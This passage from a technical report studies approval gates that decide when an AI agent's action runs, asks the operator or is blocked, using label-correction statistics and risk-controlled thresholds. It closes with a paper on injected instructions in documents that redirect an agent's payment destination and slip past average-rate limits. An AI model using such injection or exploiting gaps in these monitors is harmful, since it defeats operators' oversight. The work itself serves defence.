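2. Predict the answer for every unlabelled action.
3. Keep the confident predictions, such as those with a probability of at least 95%, and treat them as answers. These are pseudo-labels.
4. Refit the score to the real labels and the pseudo-labels together.
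5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the pseudo-labels no longer change.

Pseudo-labelling goes wrong when nearly all labels are approvals. Suppose the gate audits 90 of the 900 middle-band actions at random and the operator rejects 4, or 4.4%. The model then predicts approval for each of the other 810 with a probability of 95.6%, which is above the 95% threshold, so all 810 are pseudo-labelled "approved". The next fit has 4 rejections in 900 actions and estimates a rejection rate of 0.44%, when the true rate is 4%. If the gate automatically runs actions with an estimated rejection rate below 1%, it would run the whole middle band, including the 36 actions a week that the operator would reject.

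Rejections can't balance this out, because an action is pseudo-labelled "rejected" only if the model gives an objection a probability of at least 95%, and even in the high band the average is 30%. Raising the threshold to 99% would leave the middle band unlabelled, but the pseudo-labels would still all be approvals, now from the low band.

The learner can avoid the damage by recording each pseudo-label as a probability, so that each of the 810 actions counts as 4.4% of an objection. The refit then gives (4 + 810 × 4.4%) / 900, which is 4.4% again, so the learner has learned nothing from the unlabelled actions.

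Related problems arise in research on reward models, which predict how much people will like an AI system's responses. *GRAM-R²* (2025) identifies the spread of pseudo-label errors from one round to the next as a main challenge of self-training. *LEASE* (2024) keeps only pseudo-labels with high confidence and low uncertainty, and warns that this filtering can narrow the data and make the model less precise.

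*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of self-training for individual users. Each user had compared between 9 and 150 pairs of responses, and all users shared a pool of thousands of responses whose ratings the researchers had removed. The method scores the pool separately for each user, converts the scores to probabilities using that user's comparisons, keeps the high-confidence predictions as pseudo-labels and retrains from scratch. The same response can therefore get opposite pseudo-labels for two users. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) learns one threshold for everybody, so it would not help tell two operators apart.

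Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of the unlabelled pool in four settings. It raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points for users in the original training data, and by 0 to 0.6 points for new users, whose situation is closer to a new deployment. These gains are small, and they would probably be smaller for a gate because an approval log may be 97% approvals, whereas the labels in these tests are perfectly balanced, with one winner and one loser in every comparison.

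The method also needed a step that keeps scores comparable between prompts. Without it, adding the pool lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points for the original users. Labels on single actions don't have this problem, but the result shows that unlabelled data can easily do harm. In a test with simulated users and 20% of labels flipped, the gain fell from 3.2 points to 0.7 when the whole pool came from AI models absent from the labelled data. An operator's own unlabelled actions are therefore probably more useful than those from another deployment.

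### Counting silence as approval

Many logs contain the same mistake even without self-training. A developer creates a column called "rejected", sets it to 0 by default and changes it to 1 when the operator objects. In the middle band, the column has 4 ones and 896 zeros, so any model trained on it learns a rejection rate of 0.44%.

Positive-unlabelled learning is a set of methods for data in which only one kind of answer gets recorded. Here the recorded answers are objections, and everything else is unknown instead of approved. Let $c$ be the chance that an objection gets recorded. If the true objection probability is $p$, the rate of recorded objections is

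$$r = c\,p \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{r}{c}$$

The operator saw a random 10% of the middle band, so $c$ is 10% and the corrected estimate is 0.44% / 10%, or 4.4%. Dividing by $c$ is inverse weighting again, since it counts each objection ten times. If the log also records approvals, the learner can get 4.4% directly from 4 rejections in 90 answers, without $c$. The correction is for logs of complaints, undos and incident reports, which don't record approvals.

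When $c$ is the same for every action, counting silence as approval distorts the weights only slightly. For small probabilities, multiplying $p$ by 0.1 lowers the score by about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), so nearly all of the error ends up in the starting level $b$. The gate still ranks actions correctly from safest to riskiest, so a developer who checks only the ranking won't notice that every objection probability is ten times too low.

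When $c$ varies across actions, the ranking suffers as well. Suppose the middle band contains 450 edits to shared documents and 450 changes to scheduled jobs. The operator would reject 18 of each, but opens the documents every day and rarely looks at the jobs:

| | Would reject | Recorded objections | Silence as approval | Divided by 10% | Divided by its own $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document edits | 18 of 450 | 3 | 0.67% | 6.7% | 4% |
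| Job changes | 18 of 450 | 1 | 0.22% | 2.2% | 4% |

Dividing by 10% gives a reasonable average of 4.4%, so the total looks right. But document edits seem three times as objectionable as job changes, and the learner would give them an extra weight of about 1.1 that reflects only where the operator looks. The gate would then request approval for more document edits and fewer job changes, widening the gap in the records.

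A single $c$ also fails across the bands, because the gate asks about all of the high band, 10% of the middle and 1% of the low. Dividing the high band's 30% by a $c$ of 10% gives an objection probability of 300%, which is impossible and therefore easy to spot. If the gate sets $c$, the log contains the right value for every action. If $c$ depends on what the operator happens to notice, random audits are needed to distinguish actions that are rarely objectionable from actions the operator rarely sees, because complaints alone can't.

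### A judge model as a source of labels

A judge model is an AI model that predicts the operator's answer for every action. It is cheap to run but makes errors. It can read the full command, the task and the operator's written policy. A judge adds new information, such as what a script does when it runs, whereas self-training only reuses the risk score's own predictions.

A judge's errors can make the share of actions it flags differ from the objection rate. Suppose the operator would reject 4% of the actions in the middle band, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2.5% of the acceptable ones. It then flags 4% × 90% + 96% × 2.5% = 6% of the band, which is 1.5 times the objection rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives the general formula and points out that people commonly report judge rates without correcting them.

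Putting the operator's past answers in a judge's prompt is an obvious way to personalise it, but may make it too lenient if most of those answers are approvals. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had a small language model mark answers to questions about videos, and changed only the four marked examples in its prompt. People accepted 56.5% of the answers in one test set. The judge accepted about 55% with two positive and two negative examples, 58% with one positive and three negative, and 86% with three positive and one negative. With three positive examples, it wrongly accepted 66 of the 200 answers and wrongly rejected 7.

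The study used one 8-billion-parameter model and one set of examples for each lopsided mix, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But an operator's record is far more lopsided than three to one, so it seems wise to show the judge equal numbers of approvals and rejections, even if this means omitting most of the approvals. Ahmad and colleagues also found that measured accuracy could vary by 18 points depending on which example they drew, so a developer should try several selections before trusting one.

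### Correcting the judge with a few real answers

Prediction-powered inference combines a judge's many cheap labels with a few real ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the judge's rate on the unlabelled cases and subtract the judge's average error on the labelled ones. Let $g_i$ be 1 if the judge flags action $i$ and $Y_i$ be 1 if the operator rejects it. With $n$ audited and $N$ unaudited actions, the estimated objection rate is

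$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unaudited}} g_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{audited}} (g_i - Y_i)$$

Suppose the judge flags 6% of the 810 unaudited middle-band actions. Among the 90 audited ones, it flags 6 and the operator rejects 4. The judge therefore overcounts rejections by 2 in 90, or 2.2 percentage points, so the estimated rejection rate is 6% − 2.2% = 3.8%.

This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, as long as the audited actions are a random sample and the judge hasn't learned from the audit answers. It is closely related to the doubly robust estimator, with the judge as the model and the same query probability for every action. A gate that audits the bands at different rates should compute the estimate separately in each band.

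The standard error shows whether the judge was worth using. For the operator's answers alone it is about 2.2 points. With the judge it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{var}(g-Y)}{n} + \frac{\text{var}(g)}{N}}$$

If all four rejected actions are among the six that the judge flagged, the judge and the operator disagree about only 2 of the 90 actions, and the standard error falls to about 1.8 points. Without a judge, the operator would have to answer about 137 questions instead of 90 to get the same precision.

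### When a judge gives no gain

If the judge flagged only three of the four rejected actions, the estimate is still 3.8%, but the standard error rises to 2.4 points. That is worse than ignoring the judge. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a number $\lambda$. At 1 the method is the original one, and at 0 it uses only the operator's answers. They choose the $\lambda$ that minimises the variance. The table applies this to the middle band:

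| Rejected actions the judge also flagged | Standard error, $\lambda = 1$ | Standard error, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Best $\lambda$ | Standard error, best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| 3 of 4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| 2 of 4 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.28 | 2.0 |
| 0 of 4 | 3.6 | 2.6 | about 0 | 2.2 |

The best $\lambda$ depends on how well the judge agrees with the operator, which is measured here on only four rejections. One more or one fewer match would change the chosen $\lambda$ a great deal. However, the estimate stays unbiased for any $\lambda$ fixed in advance, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes. A deployment with few labels could start at 0.5, or use a value from earlier weeks, and lose little precision unless the judge is nearly useless.

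It is much harder for a judge to help when objections are rare. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives a variance whose main term is the judge's total error rate divided by the number of labels. So at $\lambda = 1$, roughly speaking, the judge helps only if it disagrees with the operator about fewer actions than the operator rejects. That means being wrong on less than 4% of actions in the middle band and fewer than 1 in 1,000 in the low band.

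If a judge catches every objectionable low-band action and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest, the standard error with 90 audits is about 1.05 points at $\lambda = 1$, compared with 0.33 for the audits alone. Even the best $\lambda$ would give a standard error only about 5% lower than the audits alone. The judge's flags can still help in choosing which low-band actions to look at, but they barely improve the estimate of how many objectionable actions the band contains.

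### Training or reusing a judge

A judge trained on the operator's answers will agree with those answers more than with new ones, so if the same 90 answers both train and correct it, the correction is too small. Setting half of them aside for the correction avoids this but wastes labels. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes cross-prediction, a method for this case. With 90 labels, the learner could train five judges, each on 72 labels, and correct each judge using the other 18. Zrnic and Candès found this consistently more powerful than a single split, with more stable results. Answers used as examples in a judge's prompt can't fairly test that judge either.

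An older correction uses the audits to estimate how often the judge catches real objections and how often it flags acceptable actions, then applies the same formula as the correction for a careless operator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that this can beat human labels alone, but only in some conditions. In the middle band with four matches, the older correction also gives 3.8%.

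This correction may appeal to a vendor because error rates measured once could serve many deployments, but Fiedler's results suggest that such reuse is risky. The study had AI judges mark exam answers from two language models and scored each judge from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on the first model's answers and 0.09 on the second's. The correction formula divides by this score, so a low score magnifies every error. In one subject, using the same correction for both models ranked the worse model first with high apparent confidence.

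Unlike an exam question, a refund request can have different right answers for different operators, so a judge's error rates for one operator give little information about its error rates for another. In Fiedler's simulations, prediction-powered estimates with separate labels for each model were nearly as reliable as stated, even with poor judges. So each deployment should use its own audits to correct the judge, even if they all share the same one.

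### Debiased training

The same subtraction works for fitting weights. Schmutz and colleagues apply it to pseudo-labels. Ordinary self-training minimises the average error on real labels plus $\lambda$ times the average error on pseudo-labels. Their debiased version also computes the pseudo-label term on the labelled actions and subtracts it:

$$\text{error}_{\text{real labels}} + \lambda\,\big(\text{pseudo-error}_{\text{unlabelled}} - \text{pseudo-error}_{\text{labelled}}\big)$$

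In the middle band, self-training marked all 810 unaudited actions as approved and cut the estimated objection rate to 0.44%. The debiased version also marks the 90 audited actions as approved and subtracts the effect of doing so. The two effects cancel and the estimate stays at 4.4%, except that pseudo-labels still influence the fit where the mix of audited and unaudited actions differs by chance, for example because the audits included too few emails.

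Schmutz and colleagues prove that if labels are missing completely at random, this total is right on average for any $\lambda$. With enough data, the fitted model approaches the best one available, as it would with real labels alone. At the best $\lambda$, the variance of the estimated error is also lower, by a factor of

$$1 - \frac{n_u}{n}\,\rho^2$$

where $n_u/n$ is the unlabelled share and $\rho$ is the correlation between the real error and the pseudo-error. With 90% of the middle band unlabelled, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard error by 12%, and a correlation of 0.9 nearly halves it.

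The guarantee doesn't mean that a particular fit to 90 labels will improve, and the researchers got unsatisfactory results when they tried to estimate the best $\lambda$ from few labels. It also requires actions to be selected for labelling at random, which a gate does within each band but not across bands.

The experiments used images. On a set of skin images dominated by one diagnosis, the average accuracy per class was 26.9% with 1,000 real labels alone, 22.0% with ordinary pseudo-labels and 28.8% with debiased ones. This result is the most relevant to a gate because the pseudo-labels were biased towards the common class, just as a gate's are biased towards approvals. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, debiasing raised the accuracy of a modified version of FixMatch, a pseudo-label method, from 93.9% to 95.4%. The original FixMatch reached 95.5%, so the gain came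 partly from the modified version's weaker starting point.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic fit logistic regression in the same way, but with a judge's labels in place of pseudo-labels. This is probably the better choice for a gate, because a judge's errors don't come from the score that the learner is trying to improve, and $\rho$ is likely to be higher.

### When the missing answers aren't random

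When the operator answers audits in full, the actions labelled within a band are a random sample. Some deployments have only the answers the operator chose to give, but several methods try to use unlabelled data even then.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2022) were early to do this with deep learning, in *On Non-Random Missing Labels in Semi-Supervised Learning*. They showed that FixMatch's fixed 95% confidence threshold makes it favour the classes with the most labels. Their method gives more weight to labels from rare classes and lowers the threshold for classes with few pseudo-labels. On CIFAR-10, with 50 labels for the most common class and one for the rarest, it raised accuracy from 65.6% to 93.8%.

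That result doesn't transfer easily to approvals. The unlabelled pictures were evenly divided among the ten classes, so the method could find many rare-class examples, while objections make up only 0.75% of the agent's actions. Lowering the bar also achieves little with two classes, because the method gives each case the class to which the model assigns the highest probability. A pseudo-label of "rejected" therefore always requires an objection probability above 50%, and few actions reach that.

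Sportisse and colleagues directly estimate each class's chance of being labelled. They tested this on skin images, assuming doctors would label 70 images per diagnosis, although 71% of all images showed ordinary moles. Accuracy was 57.7% with plain pseudo-labels and about 66% with their method. It was only 49.4% with the method by Hu and colleagues, so a correction based on a wrong assumption about why labels are missing can evidently reduce accuracy.

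They also propose a test for whether an item's chance of being labelled depends on its answer. On the skin images, the test raised no alarm when the items to label were chosen at random, and it detected the dependence in all ten runs when they weren't. Because the test assumes the chance of a label depends only on the answer, it would raise a false alarm for any gate that asks more often about risky actions. A gate should therefore run it within one band at a time.

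*Improving realistic semi-supervised learning with doubly robust estimation* (Pham, Herrmann and Zabih, 2025) first uses a doubly robust estimator to estimate how common each class is among the unlabelled cases. It then holds that estimate fixed while training a pseudo-label method. On CIFAR-10, this improved one existing method in 9 of 10 settings and another in 8 of 10, mostly by less than a point and at most by 3.4 points. It made little difference on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and fewer examples of each.

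Pham and colleagues also tried putting the inverse weights directly into the training objective. When some classes had almost no chance of being labelled, this gave 67.1% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for the two-stage method. The large weights made training unstable, which also happens when one low-band objection counts as 100 objections.

These tests all use images whose correct labels don't depend on the viewer, and none involves an operator who gets tired or changes their mind. The two-stage idea is still easy to apply, because a gate can use it without pseudo-labels. The learner fits the weights to the operator's answers, estimates the overall objection rate from audits, and then adjusts $b$ until the average prediction over all 10,000 actions matches that rate. One week's audits are too noisy for this, so the learner should average about 12 weeks of audits before moving $b$ very far.

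## Setting the thresholds

The fitted score estimates how likely the operator is to object to an action. The gate also needs a threshold above which it asks the operator instead of running the action. There are two ways to set it. One is to weight each kind of mistake by how bad it is and choose the threshold with the lowest expected loss. This suits cases where the operator knows roughly how bad an interruption and an unwanted action are, and the score's probabilities are roughly right. The other is to set a limit, such as "the operator would have rejected at most 1% of the actions that ran", and choose the loosest threshold that meets it according to the labels. This suits an operator who answers to someone else, such as a customer or an auditor, and it works even if the probabilities are wrong.

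### Thresholds from costs

Let $C$ be the cost of asking one question and $L$ the loss when an action runs that the operator would have rejected. Running an action with objection probability $p$ costs $pL$ on average. Asking costs $C$, and nothing more if the operator catches every bad action. The gate should therefore ask when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If an interruption costs 2 dollars and an unwanted action costs 200, the threshold is 1%.

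If the operator catches a fraction $k$ of the bad actions, asking about a bad action prevents an average loss of $kL$ instead of $L$, so the threshold becomes $C/(kL)$. At the 13.6% rate at which Anthropic's testers caught them, asking prevents an average loss of only 27 dollars per bad action, and the threshold rises to 7.4%.

The upper threshold depends on a third cost, $B$, which is the loss when the gate blocks an action that the operator would have approved. This might be the delay while the agent finds another way. Blocking costs $(1-p)B$ on average. Asking costs $C$, plus $p(1-k)L$ for the bad actions that the operator lets through. Blocking is cheaper when

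$$p > \frac{B - C}{B + (1-k)L}$$

With $B$ at 20 dollars, the two thresholds are:

| Bad actions the operator catches | Ask above | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 90% |
| 50% | 2% | 15% |
| 13.6% | 7.4% | 9.3% |

In the deployment with 10,000 actions a week, the objection rate is 4% in the middle band and 30% in the high band. If every action had its band's rate, the gate would ask a perfect operator about both bands. With an operator who catches half of the bad actions, the gate would ask only about the middle band and block the high band. With an operator like the testers, it would run the middle band and block the high band without asking. Below a catch rate of 11%, the ask band disappears.

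These formulas leave out mistaken rejections. They also leave out the value of what the learner learns from each answer, which is a reason to ask more often than they imply. And they treat $C$ as constant, although the fortieth question of the day is more annoying than the first.

Using a single $L$ for all actions is the crudest part. A wrong payment of 20,000 dollars would put the lower threshold at 0.01%, while a bad file edit that costs 5 dollars to undo would put it at 40%. A gate that can estimate the loss should compare $pL$ with $C$ for each action. The amount of money can be used both here and as a feature of the score without double counting, because the score estimates whether the operator would object and $L$ measures how much harm a mistake would do.

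The underlying idea is older than AI agents. In *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Yu and Liu (2026) trace it to Chow, who derived the best trade-off between making errors and declining to answer.

### Calibrating the probabilities

The cost rule needs calibrated probabilities, not just a good ranking. Of the actions scored at 4%, the operator should reject about 4%. If the learner has counted silence as approval and every probability is ten times too low, a 1% threshold works like a 10% one. The gate then lets every action in the middle band run without asking, at an expected loss of 8 dollars per action, when asking a careful operator would have cost 2. Over 900 actions a week, that wastes about 5,400 dollars.

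The usual correction is Platt scaling, which replaces the score $s$ with $a + ds$ and fits $a$ and $d$ to labels not used to fit the weights. With only a few rejections, it is safer to keep $d$ at 1 and adjust only $a$, which shifts the starting level $b$ to match the audits. Suppose the average predicted objection rate in the middle band is 2% and the audits show 4%. Adding 0.71 to every score doubles the odds of an objection and roughly corrects the average. An action at 0.5% moves to 1%, the threshold for consulting the operator. This correction can still leave the estimates too low for deletions and too high for emails if those errors cancel in the average.

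Small errors near the threshold cost little, because running an action and asking the operator cost the same there. If the gate mistakenly runs actions with a true probability of up to 2%, it loses at most 2 dollars on each. Such errors are hard to avoid with few labels, since reliably telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes roughly 800.

### Inferring the cost ratio from the operator's decisions

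Few operators can say how bad an interruption is for them, but their behaviour may reveal it. Inverse decision theory infers how someone values different outcomes from their decisions, assuming those decisions are sensible. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies the simplest case, in which a person repeatedly chooses between two options without knowing which is right, such as an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. It shows that the best policy is to act whenever the probability that acting is right exceeds a threshold, and that how the person values the four possible outcomes affects the policy only through this threshold. The learner therefore has to find the probability at which the person's decisions switch.

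For a gate, one revealing decision is whether the operator looks closely. Suppose the prompt shows a one-line summary with a button that opens the full command. Opening it always incurs a loss of $C$ and avoids a loss of $L$ if the action is bad, so the switching point is $C/L$. An operator who opens the details when the probability of an objection is above about 1%, and otherwise approves from the summary, is treating an unwanted action as 100 times as bad as having to look. When the operator can't check and must approve or refuse, the switching point is $B/(B+L)$, or 9.1% with the values above.

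To locate the switching point within $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to observe

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ is the density of decisions near that point. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 20%, $p_c$ is 5, and 74 decisions locate the point within one percentage point at 95% confidence. If only one decision in 20 falls in that range and the rest are near zero, it takes about 1,500.

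Clear-cut decisions don't show how someone weighs one kind of mistake against the other. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, so that decision doesn't show whether a person puts more value on public health or on free movement. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no number of such decisions would show it. Similarly, thousands of approvals of harmless file edits don't help set a threshold.

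The theory also covers people who ignore some of the evidence, such as an operator who looks only at the amount of money. The number of decisions needed stays about the same if the learner is told what the operator ignores. Otherwise, the number grows with $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon$, and the proof needs an extra assumption about how the possible decision rules relate to one another.

Random carelessness is a bigger problem for a gate. The basic method looks for a switching point that fits every decision, and after one absent-minded click there may be no such point. Carelessness can also be mistaken for tolerance of risk, so the learner should use only decisions that the operator evidently thought about, and fit a smooth curve through them instead of a sharp step. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that the probabilities are known and that people minimise expected loss, though they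 acknowledge that real people may not. Even a rough ratio is still useful, because moderate errors in the threshold do little harm.

### Thresholds from a guaranteed error rate

The second route is risk control, which Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, developed for medical images, protein structures and other prediction problems. For the gate's lower threshold, it works like this:

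1. Fit the score, then collect labels from random audits that play no part in the fit.
2. For a candidate threshold, count a loss of 1 for each audited action that the gate would have run and the operator rejected, and 0 for every other audited action. A stricter threshold makes the gate ask more, so the loss can only fall or stay the same.
3. Convert the count into an upper confidence bound, the highest true rate of false allows that is still plausible given the labels.
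4. Start from the strictest threshold and loosen it step by step. Stop when the bound reaches the limit, and use the last threshold that stayed below it.

Suppose the operator answers 300 random audits and rejects three actions, which had scored 3%, 8% and 40%. A gate that runs everything scored below 3% has no false allows among the 300, and the 95% upper bound on its false-allow rate is 0.99%. If it runs everything below 8%, it has one false allow and the bound is 1.6%. Raising the threshold above 8% adds a second false allow and raises the bound to 2.1%. So with a limit of 2% the gate can run actions scored below 8%, and with a limit of 1% only those below 3%.

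With 95% probability over the draw of the labels, the true rate is within the limit. Trying many thresholds does not weaken this guarantee, even though one of them could pass by luck. The true rate only rises as the threshold loosens, so it crosses the limit at a single point. The method fails only if the bound is too low at that point, which happens at most 5% of the time.

The guarantee holds even if the predicted probabilities are badly calibrated. If they rank actions badly, it still holds, but the gate sends more actions to the operator for approval. The method assumes that the audited actions are a random sample of the same kind of work the agent will do later. If the gate uses earlier answers to choose which actions to ask about, the method needs different bounds.

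### The price in labels

For a yes-or-no loss, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound. If the true false-allow rate is $R$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ random labels is $(1-R)^n$. The bound is the value of $R$ at which that chance falls to 5%, which is roughly $3/n$. The table shows how many labels it takes to certify a limit at 95% confidence:

| False allows seen | Limit 5% | Limit 1% | Limit 0.1% |
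|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,300 |

The number of labels needed depends heavily on the choice of bound. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler bound that many textbooks use, would require almost 15,000 labels to certify a false-allow rate of at most 1%, even with no false allows in the sample.

The gate's true false-allow rate also has to be well below the limit for the gate to have a good chance of passing. At a true rate of 0.1%, the gate has a 74% chance of making no false allows in 299 labels. At 0.5%, which is half the limit, that chance falls to 22%.

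Conformal risk control is a close relative with a weaker guarantee and a lower price. It picks the loosest threshold at which

$$\frac{\text{false allows seen} + 1}{n + 1} \le \text{limit}$$

With no false allows among the labels, 19 labels are enough for a 5% limit on the error rate and 99 for a 1% limit. But the error rate stays within the limit only on average, across all the samples of labels that could have been drawn. That may be enough for a vendor that sets thresholds for hundreds of similar deployments, but an operator with one deployment has no assurance that its own error rate is within the limit.

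Both versions certify the rate of bad actions recorded by the operator, so careless labels undermine the guarantee. If the operator catches only 13.6% of bad actions even in audits, the true rate could be as high as 7.4% when the certified rate is 1%. If the operator mistakenly rejects 1% of good actions, a sample of 299 labels will contain about three false objections, enough to fail a gate that has made no mistakes. The operator should answer these audits slowly and confirm every rejection.

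### Per action run or per action proposed

An error rate can be the number of false allows per action proposed or per action run. The loss in step 2 is zero whenever the gate asks, so averaging it over all the audited actions gives the rate per action proposed. Yu and Liu write the two rates as $E[AL]$ and $E[AL]/E[A]$, where $A$ is 1 if the system acts and $L$ here is the error. The second rate is the first divided by the share of actions that run.

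In the running example, the two rates are nearly equal because the gate runs most actions. If it runs the low and middle bands, it produces 45 false allows, about 0.45% by either count. A limit as loose as 1% would have no effect here, because running all 10,000 actions without asking would produce only 75 false allows, or 0.75%.

For a strict gate, the error rate per action proposed can be very different from the error rate per action run. If a gate runs only 1,000 of 10,000 proposed actions, and 50 of the actions it runs are mistakes, the rates are 0.5% and 5%. The second is closer to what most people would mean by "how often does it do something I don't want?"

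To certify the rate per action run, the learner counts only labels on actions that would run, so a 1% limit requires 299 such labels. This rate can fall as the threshold loosens, for instance if most of the newly admitted actions are harmless, so the argument from a single crossing point no longer applies. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, prove that the procedure is still valid if the learner fixes the order of the thresholds in advance and stops at the first failure. Yu and Liu bound the per-run rate together with the share of cases the system handles, since a system can achieve a low error rate by doing almost nothing. Their method certified more cases than a standard method on one set of images but brought no gain on another.

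### Certified thresholds for agents

Several papers in 2026 applied conformal risk control to agents that use tools, and the choice of denominator changes what their results mean. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, set a threshold for a whole run instead of a single action. Each step, such as retrieving a document or calling a tool, gets a risk score $S_j$ between 0 and 1, and the score for the run is

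$$S = 1 - \prod_j (1 - S_j)$$

If each of three steps has a 10% chance of error and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in the run is 27%. The system accepts runs that score below the threshold and intervenes in the rest by abstaining, trying again or sending the case to a person. The method calibrates the threshold on complete past runs, so the steps within a run may depend on each other in any way.

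In the most realistic test, an agent retrieved public Wikipedia passages and sometimes called a counting tool, and the researchers made both harder halfway through. The target was 8%:

| After the change | Reported risk | Runs with an intervention | Failures among accepted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score based on the final answer only | 35.5% | 56.4% | about 81% |
| ToolChain-CRC | 5.5% | 86.4% | about 40% |

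The last column is calculated from the other two. The paper calls the reported figure "accepted-trajectory risk", but its formula counts an intervention as zero loss, so the 5.5% is a share of all runs. The system accepted only 13.6% of runs, which means about 40% of the accepted runs failed (5.5 divided by 13.6). The test was severe, with a failed retrieval in 91% of the tasks, and the method clearly picked out better runs than the final-answer score did.

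The ordinary guarantee doesn't hold when the agent's work changes. A version that scored whole runs but didn't adapt to the change had a reported risk of 22.9%, almost three times the target.

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, use the same formula for agents that operate a phone. One model scores each proposed tap or typed entry, and the threshold decides whether it runs. If it doesn't run, a second model decides whether to reconsider, ask the user or abort. They say a budget of 0.01 ensures that, on average, "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful". But their formula, too, limits harmful actions as a share of all proposed actions, so if the gate runs half of them, up to 2% of those it runs can be harmful.

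On 150 harmful tasks, CORA's harm rate was 4.37%, above the 3.58% of AutoGLM-VLM, an agent with no added safeguard. CORA was much better at intervening when it should, with an F1 score of 85% compared with 40%. It intervened needlessly in 19% of cases on the harmful tasks and 0.4% on ordinary ones. The test tasks came from a different source than the calibration data, so the guarantee didn't cover them.

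Opoku and Banahene also show how to combine the two routes. Risk control identifies the thresholds that meet the limit, and the system picks the one with the lowest total cost of failures and interventions. Any threshold stricter than the loosest permitted one keeps the guarantee, so a gate can compute both the cost threshold and the certified threshold and use the lower one.

### Lowering the price with unlabelled actions

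Semi-supervised risk control adds unlabelled cases to the calculation through prediction-powered inference. Einbinder and colleagues developed it for a fixed set of labels, while Ziyu Xu, Nikos Karampatziakis and Paul Mineiro independently combined the same two methods for a system that chooses which cases to label. The version by Einbinder and colleagues for yes-or-no losses, applied to a gate with a judge model, splits the false-allow rate into two parts:

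$$\text{false-allow rate} \le \text{runs and judge flags it} + \text{runs, judge passes it, operator rejects it}$$

The thousands of unlabelled actions give a tight bound on the first part. The operator's labels are needed only for the second part, which counts the judge's misses. The permitted 5% chance of error is split between the two bounds, and most of it goes to the second because labels are scarce. The sum of the two is a valid bound however inaccurate the judge is.

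Suppose the true objection rate across the middle band is 4%, and a gate must certify a limit of 8% to run the whole band. With labels alone, this typically takes about 130 labels. With 12 weeks of unlabelled actions and a judge that never errs, the upper bound on the share of actions flagged is about 4.5%. That leaves 3.5% for misses, so about 90 labels without a miss are enough. The imperfect judge from the earlier example flags 6% of the band, so the gate needs about 220 labels without a miss, which is more than with labels alone.

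The method can't reduce the 59 and 299 labels needed when the sample contains no false allows. Bounding the judge's misses alone takes slightly more labels than that, because the first bound uses part of the permitted error. A judge saves labels when false allows are fairly common and the limit is loose, so it doesn't save any in the low band.

The published experiments are in that favourable range. In the first, Einbinder and colleagues had an image classifier output a set of possible labels for each picture, and required with 90% confidence that the true label be missing from at most 15% of the sets. For pictures without a real label, they used the classifier's best guess, which was correct about 81% of the time. With few real labels, the yes-or-no method gave less variable and less overcautious results than real labels alone. More accurate guesses improved the results further. Treating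 the guesses as real labels broke the guarantee. A version that relied on a large-sample approximation missed its target 18% of the time with 130 labels, instead of the permitted 10%.

The second experiment let a language model stop reading a film review early if this barely reduced accuracy. With 300 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled reviews, the yes-or-no method usually stopped earlier than labels alone allowed, while a more general version never stopped early. With 4,000 labels, the general version did better. A deployment with a few hundred answers should therefore use the yes-or-no method, if it uses a judge at all. The image experiment also made this method look better than it would on approvals, because a guessed label there could never produce an error that the true label didn't. A judge of approvals raises false alarms, and each one loosens the bound.

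*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the same correction to track the error rate of a model already in use.

### Rare and severe actions

A gate can meet a limit on its average error rate and still fail often on a small class of actions that matters most. Suppose 80 of the 10,000 weekly actions are irreversible, and the gate meets a limit of 0.5% false allows per action proposed. That limit permits 50 false allows a week, and all 50 could be irreversible actions. The gate would then wrongly allow 62.5% of the irreversible actions.

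*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) proves the general rule that if a class makes up a share $q$ of the cases, a limit of $\alpha$ on the average error rate guarantees only a limit of $\alpha/q$ for that class. The paper studies attacks that hide instructions in a document to change part of an agent's tool call, such as the account that receives a payment. Fields that determine where an action goes make up about 12% of the fields in its data, so a 1% limit on the average permits errors in about 8% of these destination fields. In one benchmark, a system with an average limit of 10% had an overall error rate of 2.9%, even though it let through every attacked destination field.

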